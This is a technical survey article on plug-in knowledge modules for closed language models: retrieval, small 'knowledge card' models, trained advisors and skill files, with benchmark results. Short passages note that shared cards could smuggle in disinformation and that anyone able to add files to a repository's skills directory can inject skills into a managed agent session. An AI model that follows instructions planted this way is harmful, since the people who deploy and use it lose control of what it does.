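# Plug-in Knowledge Modules for Closed Language Models: Correction, Attack and Oversight

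## Closed models and what can be changed from outside

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. Those probabilities are determined by the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the two main stages of training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on additional data, for instance to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

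A closed model can draw on two sources of knowledge when it answers. The first is parametric knowledge, which the model stored in its weights during training. It is broad but patchy. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) note in *REPLUG* that models cannot represent all the rare facts in their training text and are prone to making facts up. Parametric knowledge is also limited to what the training data covers.

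The other place is the context, which is all the text a model receives before it answers, including the question, the earlier conversation, any standing instructions and any attached documents. Anthropic compares it to a working memory. This text doesn't change the weights, and it affects a later conversation only if someone supplies it again. Contexts have become very large. *Anthropic — Claude Fable 5*, a model card from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives a limit of one million tokens for a model launched in June 2026. At Anthropic's rule of thumb of 3.5 English characters per token, that is about 3.5 million characters, or roughly seven novels.

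### What a closed model withholds

A closed model is a language model that outsiders can query but whose weights they cannot read or change. Research papers often call it a "black box". GPT-6, Claude and Gemini 4 are closed, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Meta's Llama 3.1. The provider is the company that runs the closed model, the deployer builds a product on it, and the user uses that product. If a city library puts a chatbot based on Claude on its website, Anthropic is the provider, the library is the deployer and anyone who types a question is a user.

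Besides the weights, the provider withholds the gradients (calculations of how each weight should change to improve an answer) and the internal representations (the vectors the model computes between input and output). Many earlier methods of giving models new knowledge therefore cannot be used on closed models. Shi and colleagues list Atlas and RETRO, which need gradients because they train the language model itself to use retrieved documents, and kNN-LM, which needs internal representations because it blends the model's predictions with those drawn from similar stored passages.

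Very large models are hard to change even when their weights are open. By the same paper's figures, fine-tuning the open model BLOOM-176B took 72 graphics processors at about $15,000 each, or over a million dollars of hardware.

### The channels that providers leave open in late 2026

The control surface of a closed model is the set of inputs that outsiders can use to change its output. Providers decide how large it is, and during 2026 the main providers have expanded it for text and reduced it for most other kinds of input.

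Every provider accepts prompts, and most of the features added recently are ways to give the model more text. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the Files API, which lets customers upload a document and refer to it in their requests, left beta testing on 19 August 2026. Agent Skills, which are packages of instructions that the model loads for a task, left beta on the same day. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list Word, PowerPoint and Excel files and web addresses among the inputs of Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, along with "grounding" in Google Search, which supplies the model with search results. OpenAI's GPT-6 supports tool calling, in which the model requests an action from the deployer's software and gets the result back in its context. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also load skills.

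Token probabilities are a different kind of channel. They change nothing by themselves, but an outsider who can see how probable the model found each token can measure how much a given document helped, and can tune a module accordingly. Deployers also use them as a rough signal of confidence. This channel has largely closed:

- **OpenAI.** An error message quoted in the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", meaning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. A developer in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, still obtained probabilities from those two models by switching reasoning off. OpenAI offers no such switch on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, though it does on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The vendor EvoLink reports that Astra rejects requests for token probabilities.
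- **Anthropic.** In Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software kit, the entry for the probability field is "always empty".
- **Google.** The public evidence is thin. A developer reported in the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* that the older Gemini 2.0 Flash refused the request, which settles little about Gemini 4.

Providers are also restricting sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each token is. AWS lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature for Claude Fable 5, and in August Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the main calls of its Python SDK.

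The last channel is hosted fine-tuning. The customer supplies training examples, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer then queries the altered model without seeing its weights. The three companies differ here, and OpenAI is winding its service down. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, dropped inactive organisations on 2 July, and will accept no new jobs after 6 January 2027. OpenAI retires tuned models along with their base models, so tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027.

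Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through its own interface, although it invites interested customers to ask. For a time, customers could tune Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon Bedrock, which AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2024) announced as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed that small model as the only tunable Claude, and only in the us-west-2 region. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives 10 September 2026 as its end-of-life date in that region. Customers could also tune Amazon's own Nova models on Bedrock.

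Google Cloud, by contrast, made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026. But its announcements of Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon that month do not list tuning among the models' capabilities. Deployers who want to adapt the newest closed models will therefore have to use text in most cases.

### Knowledge modules

A knowledge module is a separable component, chosen by someone other than the provider, that adds text to a closed model's context. Modules can usefully be sorted by what produces the text.

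A retriever with a corpus copies passages from existing documents. A small language model writes new text for each question. It may be a knowledge card, which is trained on one domain and writes background facts, or an advisor, which learns by reinforcement learning to write advice that improves the larger model's output. A skill file contains fixed text that a person or a model wrote in advance. Anthropic's *Core capabilities* describes skills as instructions and scripts that load progressively, meaning the agent sees a short description first and opens the rest when the task requires it.

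Plug-in modules are easier to distinguish from some neighbouring techniques than from others. An ordinary prompt also adds text, but someone writes it for one occasion or product. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) objects that a static prompt cannot adapt to diverse inputs, a gap that retrievers and small models fill. A skill file is the module closest to a prompt. It differs mainly in being a package, with its own author, that people can share, install and remove.

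Unlike fine-tuning, a module leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan et al., 2025) sorts methods of adding domain knowledge into four types: dynamic injection, static embedding, modular adapters and prompt optimisation. Static embedding and adapters work on the weights, so outsiders can apply them to a closed model only with the provider's help. When a provider retires a model, any tuned version disappears with it, but the deployer can use a module with the successor, since any model can read text. The deployer would have to test whether the text helps the successor as much.

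A tool that sends an e-mail or deletes a file changes something in the world, whereas a module only changes what the model reads. Real products mix the two. A web search tool returns text, so it works as a module. A skill that contains scripts can both supply text and take actions. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard, connects models to data sources and tools through the same interface.

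### Where an adapter fits

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes the behaviour of a model whose weights are available, though people often speak of "plugging an adapter into" a model as if it were a knowledge module. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA instead of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 4, B and A together hold 32,768, or 0.2% as many. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* recommends LoRA because it costs less and needs less data than full fine-tuning, though full fine-tuning has higher potential quality.

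The addition W + BA has to happen where W is stored, which can be the user's own computer for an open model but is the provider's data centre for a closed one. The user can send only text to the data centre, so they cannot attach an adapter to the closed model. They can attach one to the small open model that generates a module's text, which the closed model then receives as input.

The exception is an adapter that the provider trains and hosts. Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a practical exercise for developers, gives an example. The developer uploads up to 1,000 examples of articles with summaries and chooses an adapter size of four, which sets the rank. Google then trains a LoRA adapter for Gemini 3.5 Flash on its own machines in about 45 minutes. It keeps the weights and gives the developer an address for sending questions.

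### One question through retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents that match a question and adding them to the context before the model answers. Suppose a reader asks the library's chatbot whether it is possible to renew a book that someone else has reserved. The corpus, i.e. the collection of documents from which the retrieval system fetches, contains the library's rules and notices, cut into short passages. In the design of Shi and colleagues, which is typical, the question then takes this route:

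1. Before any question arrives, an encoder (a small neural network) has turned each passage d into a vector E(d), a long list of numbers. It does this by averaging the vectors that its last layer computes for the passage's tokens. Passages on similar subjects tend to get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. The same encoder turns the question x into a vector E(x).
3. The retriever compares the question with the passages by the cosine of the angle between their vectors: s(d, x) = cos(E(d), E(x)). The score is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
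4. The k passages with the highest scores go into the context, ahead of the question.
5. The closed model answers on the basis of all this text.

Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question be (3, 4), a passage on reservations (4, 3), one on renewals (0, 5) and one on opening hours (4, −3). The passages score 0.96, 0.80 and 0. With k = 2, only the passages on reservations and renewals enter the context. The score measures only how well a passage matches the question. A renewal rule the library abolished last year may score as high as the current one, and no step in the list checks which is true.

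Older models had short contexts, which limited k. Shi and colleagues got round this by running the model k times, each time with a single passage d, and averaging the probabilities it gave to each next token y:

p(y | x, D′) = Σ λ(d, x) · p(y | d, x)

Here D′ is the set of retrieved passages, and the weight λ(d, x) is e^s(d, x) divided by the sum of the same expression over all of D′. In the library example, the weights are 0.54 and 0.46.

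They also used the probabilities to train the retriever. For each of 800,000 snippets of text, they used the first half as the question, retrieved 20 documents and measured the probability that a GPT-3 model gave the true second half when supplied with each document. They then adjusted the retriever's encoder to bring its ranking of the documents closer to the model's. The language model stayed frozen. On MMLU, a test with exam questions from 57 subjects, OpenAI's Codex scored 68.3% alone, 71.4% with an off-the-shelf retriever and 71.8% with the trained one. Most of the gain came from supplying documents.

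These models are long out of date, and both refinements need token probabilities that providers now mostly withhold. A deployer who builds on GPT-6 Astra or Claude has to put all the passages into one context instead. This is much less limiting than it was in 2023, because the context now has room for a million tokens.

### Who can influence the text

The provider trains the model and may add its own instructions. If it runs the web search, it also selects the results. The deployer writes the product's standing instructions and chooses the module, the corpus and the number k. The user supplies the question and perhaps some files. The module maker is whoever trained the encoder or the small language model, or wrote the skill. This may be the deployer or a stranger who published the module on a public marketplace.

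A source's author is the easiest of these parties to overlook, because the author may not know that the chatbot exists. At the library, the authors are mostly staff. If the library adds readers' book reviews to the corpus, every reviewer becomes an author too, and if it turns on web search, so does anyone with a web page.

Roles can also shift without a deliberate decision. Since 7 August 2026, a session of Anthropic's managed agents that opens a GitHub repository (a shared folder of code) has automatically made any skills in a particular directory of that repository available to the agent. Anyone who can add files to that directory can act as a module maker for the session, even if the deployer only meant to give the agent code to work on.

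## Small models that supply missing facts

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2023) coined the term "knowledge card" in *Knowledge Card* and ran the fullest early test of the method. They trained 25 small models on different bodies of text to write background facts, then fed the output to closed models from OpenAI.

Feng and colleagues chose many small models over one large corpus because different communities produce different kinds of knowledge and update them at different speeds. If biomedical papers, election news and legal contracts each have their own small model, or "card", a hospital can replace the medical card without changing the others, and outsiders can train and share new ones. They acknowledge that the same openness would let someone pass off a card full of disinformation as a harmless one.

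### How Knowledge Card works

Each card began as OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights), which the researchers trained further on a single source. The sources included Wikipedia, biomedical literature, news, Reddit posts, film reviews and several knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts that the researchers first turned into sentences. Training took between seven hours and ten days per card. The system gives a card the question, and the card's continuation of the text becomes a "knowledge document".

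Models this small often wander off the subject or make things up, so the documents go through three selectors:

1. **Relevance.** The system keeps the documents with the highest cosine similarity to the question, as a retriever does.
2. **Brevity.** A summarisation model shortens each document so that several fit into the context.
3. **Factuality.** Each document gets two scores between 0 and 1. One measures whether the summary is faithful to the original document. For the other, the system searches Wikipedia, and a fact-checking model rates how well each article it finds supports the document. The best rating counts. The average of the two scores is the document's factuality score, s.

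The system could simply keep the documents with the highest scores. But a true statement about a recent event may find little support in Wikipedia, so Feng and colleagues added some chance. The system takes the k documents with the highest scores and draws from them at random. A document dᵢ in this group has the probability

p(dᵢ | q) = e^s(dᵢ) / Σ e^s(dⱼ)

where q is the question and the sum runs over the k documents. All other documents have a probability of zero.

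Suppose k is 3 and the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The exponentials are 2.46, 2.23 and 1.22, which add up to 5.91, so the probabilities are about 0.42, 0.38 and 0.21. The poorly supported document still has about a one-in-five chance of being drawn first. If the system draws two different documents, it will include the weak one almost half the time.

The formula is lenient because the scores only range from 0 to 1. A document with a perfect score is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to get through as one with no support. Only the cut-off at k is strict, and under the default settings it can remove at most one document, because five documents reach this stage and k must be larger than three, the number that go on to the closed model.

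There are two ways to connect the cards to the closed model. In **bottom-up** integration, every card generates three documents for each question, so 25 cards produce 75 documents. The relevance selector keeps five of these, and the factuality selector then keeps three of the five, which go into the context before the question. This method can combine knowledge from several fields, which helps with questions such as those about a news article that mixes medicine and politics. However, it adds text even when the closed model could answer correctly without it.

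In **top-down** integration, the system first prompts the closed model to indicate whether it needs more information. The prompt includes examples of questions the model can answer alone and questions it cannot. If the output is "no", the model answers directly, and if it is "yes", the system activates one card. Under "automatic" selection, the closed model generates a description of the missing information, and the system finds the card whose description matches best. Under "explicit" selection, the model picks a card from a list. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who the senior senator from Tom Brady's birthplace is. The closed model generates a request for the state Brady is from, and a card supplies his hometown of San Mateo, California.

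Top-down integration is limited by how well the closed model recognises gaps in its own knowledge. Feng and colleagues found a non-negligible number of cases where the model declined help and then answered wrongly. When they tried three wordings of the yes/no question offering help, the model's reply changed with the wording in 20.1% of cases.

### What the cards added, and where they did harm

The clearest test used facts too recent for the closed model to know. The researchers collected the results of 510 races in the United States midterm elections of November 2022 and trained a card on news about those elections. The closed model was Codex, an OpenAI language model whose training data ended before the elections. It shares its name with the company's present coding agent. The first three columns below give the percentage of correct answers, and the last gives the number correct in the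 88 races where the incumbent was not re-elected.

| Set-up | Name the winner | Choose from two | Choose from four | Correct out of 88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 55.1 | 90.9 | 60.8 | 1 |
| Bottom-up | 83.6 | 81.6 | 64.5 | 63 |
| Top-down, automatic | 87.5 | 89.5 | 63.0 | 77 |
| Top-down, explicit | 75.3 | 91.9 | 67.6 | 42 |

The last column is the most informative because Codex could do reasonably well on the whole test by naming incumbents, most of whom won, but that strategy fails in these 88 races. With the card, Codex got 77 of them right, 76 more than without it. For example, it named John Fetterman as the new senator for Pennsylvania, where it had previously named Bob Casey. These 76 races make up a little under half of the overall gain of about 165. In the other races it gained, the card supplied names that Codex had missed for other reasons.

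When a retriever pasted in the most similar articles from the same election news, Codex scored 52.1% at naming the winner, slightly below its score without help. A model with 1.3 billion parameters therefore updated one with 175 billion on a subject where retrieval had failed.

The gains were smaller on subjects that Codex already knew. On MMLU, the exam benchmark, the best variant raised Codex's score from 68.3% to 72.8%, one point above REPLUG with its trained retriever. In a test of misinformation detection, the model classified about 3,000 news articles as trustworthy or untrustworthy. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each category so that a large category cannot dominate, rose from 65.6% to 91.3%.

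In the same experiments, however, bottom-up integration cut Codex's accuracy from 90.9% to 81.6% when the model had to choose between the two leading candidates. This is even lower than the 83.6% the same system achieved when it had to name the winner without any options, so a shortage of facts can't explain the drop. Feng and colleagues warn that bottom-up integration may add irrelevant text, and the top-down variants, which use one card or none, lost little or no accuracy on this task.

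Adding more cards did not always help either. In another experiment, the researchers added five cards one after the other to ChatGPT, again with bottom-up integration and the misinformation test. Balanced accuracy rose from 80.1% without cards to 85.7% with four, then fell to 76.5% when they added the fifth, which was trained on Wikipedia. Macro F1, which also penalises false alarms, rose from 73.1 to 75.3 at the same step. So the Wikipedia card changed the kinds of mistakes ChatGPT made, and whether that is an improvement depends on which mistakes matter to the deployer. When the researchers added each card to Codex on its own, the Wikipedia card was among the two most helpful, so testing cards individually would have missed the problem.

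The factuality selector scores documents by their support in Wikipedia, so it favours older facts and subjects with many articles. This bias is awkward for a system meant to deliver new knowledge, and Feng and colleagues list it among their limitations. Removing the selector isn't an attractive solution, because it contributed more to performance than the other two selectors.

### Three other designs

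REPLUG, the retrieval method of Shi and colleagues described earlier, trains only the retriever and needs the closed model's token probabilities. With Wikipedia as the corpus, it raised Codex's score from 40.6% to 45.5% on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, and from 73.6% to 77.3% on TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark. An earlier method that pasted ten retrieved documents into a single context, without using probabilities, reached 44.2% and 76.0%. A deployer who can no longer see probabilities therefore loses only 1.3 points on each test.

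Shi and colleagues also found that random documents made the model's predictions worse, so the documents' content matters and averaging alone does not help. Predictions improved most for rare names. In a passage about the Chinese poet Li Bai, a retrieved document improved the prediction of the name by 15%, while predictions for most other words changed by less than 5%.

Parametric Knowledge Guiding, by contrast, trains a writer. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Large Language Models with Parametric Knowledge Guiding*, fine-tuned the open model LLaMa-7B on pairs of questions and background passages. For medical exam questions, the passages were the explanations that came with the training set. The closed model, an InstructGPT version from OpenAI, only had to accept text. Its scores rose as follows:

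- from 59.4% to 67.3% on checking factual claims
- from 16.9% to 28.8% on questions whose answers are in Wikipedia tables
- from 44.4% to 47.4% on medical exam questions
- from 71.7% to 80.8% on school science questions, some with pictures

Privacy was one of the reasons for this design. An organisation can train the module on its own machines without giving its training data to the provider. That protects the collection as a whole, but the provider still receives whatever the module writes in answer to a question, as part of the context.

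Luo and colleagues also replaced LLaMa-7B with smaller models. With OPT-1.3B, which Feng and colleagues used to make the cards in Knowledge Card, the closed model scored 33.9% on the medical questions, more than ten points below its unaided score. It also did slightly worse than it had unaided on factual claims and tables. A small model that writes fluent but wrong background text is worse than no module. Knowledge Card's selectors may explain why such a weak model was usable there, but nobody has run the two systems on the same questions.

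The third design, *BLADE* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2025), takes the most work to train. The researchers started with BLOOMZ-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, and continued its training on legal or medical texts. They then gave ChatGPT practice questions with the correct answers and had it explain the knowledge needed to answer them. They kept an explanation only if ChatGPT could reach the right answer with it, and fine-tuned the small model on those that passed.

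In the last step, they tuned a "soft prompt", a few adjustable vectors that go into the small model along with the question. The closed model gives no gradients, so the researchers had to search by trial and error for the setting that led to the most correct final answers:

p* = arg max E[h(f([g(Ap, X); X]), Y)]

Here X is a question and Y its correct answer. The small model g generates a passage, the closed model f receives the passage and the question, and h scores the result. To keep the search manageable, p is a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix A expands into the full soft prompt. *BLADE*, a 2024 preprint, uses ten numbers, five soft tokens and at most 50 rounds of search. The method needs only text access to the closed model, but it makes many queries, because each round sends a batch of training questions.

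ChatGPT's accuracy on JEC-QA, a set of questions on Chinese law, rose from 19.38% to 25.46%. The scores are low partly because a question can have several correct options, and an answer counts only if it includes all of them and no others. ChatGPT's scores on the five parts of a Chinese medical licensing test rose from 36–48% to 56–63%.

Li and colleagues also measured what each step contributed, using the open model ChatGLM2-6B in place of ChatGPT. ChatGLM2-6B scored 25.33% alone and 23.89% with the original small model. Training the small model on legal texts raised the score to 24.85%, still lower than ChatGLM2-6B alone. Fine-tuning on the explanations then raised it to 26.23%, and adding the soft prompt raised it to 28.01%. Training on legal texts was not enough to make the small model useful, and it also had to learn what sort of passage helps another model. All of these tests were multiple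 choice, and Li and colleagues leave open whether the method works for longer answers.

### Small models or documents as a store of facts

The evidence from Feng and colleagues and from Li and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that a small model is a better source of knowledge than a retriever. Feng and colleagues compared Knowledge Card with REPLUG on the misinformation test, limiting both to Wikipedia. Knowledge Card's bottom-up variant reached a balanced accuracy of 90.0%, its top-down variants just under 81%, and REPLUG 78.8%. But the cards' output had to pass a factuality check that searches Wikipedia, so Knowledge Card also contained a retriever.

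BLADE's comparison is more useful because it separates two kinds of legal question. On questions about definitions and concepts, ChatGPT scored nearly the same with the best retriever (28.20%) as with the small model (28.45%). On questions that describe a case and ask how the law applies, the small model had a clearer lead, 23.67% to 21.19%. One of these questions concerns a contract that a man signed during an episode of mental illness. The retriever returned a rule on criminal suspects with mental illness, which has similar wording but does not apply to a civil dispute. The small model described the civil procedure. Its advantage therefore seems to have been in fitting the law to the case, since the documents supplied the facts just as well.

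The retriever was also at some disadvantage in this comparison because it could supply only one document. Li and colleagues tried more documents with ChatGLM2-6B, but the score rose from 27.02% with one document to just 27.19% with five, and fell to 26.36% with nine. The choice of retriever mattered much more. With the full legal corpus, ChatGPT scored 23.82% with the best retriever and 19.20% with BM25, an older method that matches keywords. The BM25 score is slightly below ChatGPT's score with no documents.

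*Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025) argues from earlier research that the number of facts a model can hold depends on its parameter count, so a small model holds only a fraction of what a large one does, whatever its training data. However, according to the same paper, the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark score halves about every 3.5 months. Much of that progress may be in reasoning and following instructions, which would not help a module meant to store facts.

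A small model may hold enough facts about well-documented subjects. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 medical questions. Google's specialised MedGemma scored 84.7% with 27 billion parameters and 78.1% with 4 billion, which is small enough to run on a laptop. The larger version beat two much bigger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. But exam questions mostly cover facts that appear in many textbooks. A corpus has the advantage for facts that may appear in only one document, such as a hospital's own procedures or a rare drug interaction.

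Documents are also easier to maintain. If the library from the earlier example abolishes a rule on renewals, it can delete the page, and the retriever will stop returning it. With a card, the library would have to retrain the model and then check that the old rule was gone. The source of a claim is also easier to find with documents. Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026), who work on nuclear fusion at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the chip maker NVIDIA, point out in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* that once information has gone into a model's weights, it is hard to trace an answer back to whatever influenced it. Retrieval preserves this link better, but it does not settle contradictions between documents, and in their field the published literature leans towards experiments that succeeded.

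This makes retrieval the sensible default for most deployers. A small model is worth training when questions require applying knowledge to a situation, or when the relevant material is spread over too many documents for a few passages to cover. The two also combine well. Luo and colleagues, whose module sometimes produced false background text, suggest adding retrieval to keep it accurate.

### Do modules still help frontier models?

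Codex, InstructGPT and the ChatGPT of 2023 are obsolete, and their successors contain far more knowledge, so a small model may add less to them. In BLADE's preprint, the small model raised ChatGPT's score on CaseHOLD, a set of English questions about American court rulings, only from 62.58% to 64.78%, an increase that was not statistically significant. The preprint suggests that ChatGPT's training data already included legal texts of this kind.

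Radha and colleagues found the same pattern with much newer models. They wrote 250 questions on inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers compress a fuel capsule until it ignites, and gave models access to the scientific literature through two research tools. The score of Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, rose from 34.7 to 48.5 with one tool and 49.4 with the other. GPT-5.4 went from 63.2 to 63.9 and 64.5, which is within the margin of error. Retrieval supplied facts that Gemma 4 lacked, but few that GPT-5.4 didn't already know.

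Even among the leading models, the judges still found critical errors in 58% to 71% of the answers that required a calculation, depending on the model. More background text is unlikely to correct a model that knows the relevant physics but applies the wrong formula.

The same study shows how hard it is to build a specialist that has more knowledge than a frontier model. The team trained an open model with 49 billion parameters on about 1.3 million scientific documents, then on about a million questions and answers. Its score rose by 10.7 points, to about 40, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 69.2 without any special preparation. The researchers did not test their specialist as a module for a stronger model, but a module that scores so far below the model it assists would probably add more errors than facts. They advise checking which questions existing models can already answer, and whether retrieval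 helps, before paying for such training.

In medicine, *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 models and found that general-purpose models consistently outperformed medical ones, although the medical ones did well for their size. Extra knowledge can even hurt performance. *TransMode-LLM* (2026) used language models to predict how people travel and added knowledge about the field to the prompt. This helped some general-purpose models but was largely useless or harmful for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, particularly with larger samples. The paper's tentative explanation is that o4-mini already understood the task and the added text gave it conflicting signals.

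Results differ when the model really lacks the knowledge. *KOCO-BENCH* (2026) tests models on specialised software frameworks and supplies documentation and code to learn from. The best model answered 53.5% of the questions about these frameworks correctly. On one framework, no model solved any of the programming tasks, because none called the framework's functions correctly. Fine-tuning, LoRA adapters and ordinary retrieval brought only modest improvements. But Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved on the first try 62.5% of the tasks it attempted. The agent can search files and use tools, so it can look up what it needs as it works instead of relying on passages that a module chose in advance.

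Web search makes it harder still for a small model to supply facts that a frontier model lacks, since the frontier model can now look up the winner of an election by itself. The most relevant evidence comes from a study of medical questions. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all three with web search switched on. In the study, 149 physicians judged pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. They judged answers in their own specialty without knowing which system had written them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate.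 OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8 points, on the quality of its sources.

This result calls for caution because the questions came from OpenEvidence's own platform and the company ran the survey, although under a plan agreed with outside researchers. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. The lead shrank to 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench, a separate benchmark. Another recent study instead found general-purpose tools ahead of specialised ones, including OpenEvidence. That study had 12 graders from a single institution and took its questions from a company version of ChatGPT. Each study may therefore have favoured the tool whose users supplied the questions.

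OpenEvidence is also a complete product, so it is hard to separate how much of its lead comes from better sources and how much from the way it writes for doctors. None of these studies attached a small fact-writing model to a frontier model with web search, the test that would show whether Knowledge Card's approach still works. The election card would probably be redundant today. The most promising remaining uses involve facts that a search engine cannot reach, such as a company's internal rules or unpublished experiments, but a user could also simply give the closed model those documents.

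## Small models that steer how a closed model answers

A closed model can have all the facts it needs and still answer badly. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) gives an example from finance. A client asks for a company's quarterly revenue by product category, but the company publishes only each category's percentage share of sales. A research agent may fill the table with its own dollar estimates. A better answer would report the percentages and explain that the company does not disclose dollar figures. More documents would not help this agent, because what it lacks is the know-how to handle such a request.

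An advisor is a small model that gives a closed model directions for its answer, such as a method to use, a style to write in or a set of values to reflect. A knowledge card instead adds statements about the world, which someone can check against a source. A direction like "Keep the review under ten words" can be more or less useful, but it isn't true or false. In practice the two kinds of text overlap. Advice on translating a rare language has to mention what some words mean, and advice on writing a review may include a claim about the reader, such as "this reader likes short reviews".

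### Keywords and plans

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*, drew this distinction early. Their small model writes a hint from the question alone, without looking anything up. They used versions of the open model T5 with 220 to 750 million parameters and trained them in two stages. First, the small model imitated hints that the researchers had extracted from known good answers, such as the keywords of a reference summary. Then reinforcement learning, i.e. training by trial and reward, adjusted the hints to suit the closed model. The reward for a hint z on an input x was

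r(x, z) = R(x, y) − β log [π(z | x) / p(z | x)]

Here y is the closed model's answer when it receives the hint, and R scores that answer. The second term is a penalty, weighted by β, that grows as the current small model π moves away from p, the version from the end of the first stage.

The largest gain came in customer-service dialogues, where the hints were short codes for what the reply should do, such as naming the available hotels and asking which area the customer prefers. With only 80 training dialogues, ChatGPT's combined score rose from 68.4 to 96.7, an increase of 41.4%. After the first stage alone, the score was 82.8. The combined score is the average of two measures of whether replies meet the customer's requests, plus a measure of how closely their wording matches a human's. The hints improved only the average, by changing what ChatGPT did in the conversation, and did not bring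 its wording closer to a human's.

*Matryoshka* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), later renamed Matryoshka Pilot, used a larger open model, Llama 3 8B, to write whole plans, lists of sub-problems or summaries of a user's history for a closed model. GPT-4 supplied the first examples. Llama 3 8B then produced several pieces of guidance for each task, and the researchers trained it to prefer those that had led the closed model to a correct result. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 95.5% of 134 tasks with the trained model's plans and 81.3% with plans from the same model before training. The benefit was less certain for GPT-4o mini, a better closed model, which scored 77.9% on a hard set of school maths problems with the trained model's guidance and 78.0% with the untrained model's.

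### How an advisor learns from scores

Both systems needed example hints to start from, and both fixed the form of the hint in advance. Asawa and colleagues removed these requirements in their method, Advisor Models. Their advisor, for instance the open model Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, can write advice in any form. Training repeats four steps:

1. The advisor reads a task and writes several different pieces of advice.
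2. The closed model answers the task once for each piece, with that advice in its context.
3. A program, or another language model acting as judge, scores each answer.
4. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) changes the advisor's weights so that advice that led to above-average scores becomes more likely.

The comparison in the last step is simple. As Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *AdviSD*, write it, attempt i in a group gets the value

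Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (s + ε)

where Rᵢ is its reward, R̄ the group's average, s the standard deviation and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the advisor writes eight pieces of advice about one tax return, and the closed model gets the tax right with two of them. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two successful pieces get about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every value is zero and the advisor learns nothing from that tax return. This is why Asawa and colleagues removed coding problems that the closed model had failed to solve in five attempts.

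The method needs many answers from the closed model, but no gradients or token probabilities. In the researchers' example, 200 tasks, 20 rounds of training and groups of eight require 32,000 calls, which would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model. They therefore trained their advisors with cheap closed models, then used the trained advisors with expensive ones.

For harder tasks, the researchers added a first step in which the closed model writes a draft. The advisor then comments on the draft, and the closed model revises it. This makes the advisor's job easier because it only has to check an attempt, and the researchers also expected the draft to protect against harmful advice. The added step doubles the number of calls to the closed model, although for training they could prepare the drafts once and reuse them.

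In long tasks, such as repairing software, the advisor sees the closed model's recent actions and comments after every five actions. In another setup, the closed model could call the advisor whenever it needed help, but frontier models rarely did, much as in Knowledge Card's top-down mode.

### Results on taxes, code and translation

The table gives Asawa and colleagues' main results. The first three rows are the closed models that took part in training, and the last three are frontier models that received the same advisors without further training. The translation task is from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, into English, and its score measures overlap with a reference translation. A human expert scores 51.6.

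| Task and measure | Closed model | Alone | Untrained advisor | Trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 52.0 | 76.8 |
| Coding, steps per task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Translation score | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Tax returns, % correct | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | – | 85.6 |
| Coding, steps per task | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | – | 26.3 |
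| Translation score | GPT-5 | 46.2 | – | 47.8 |

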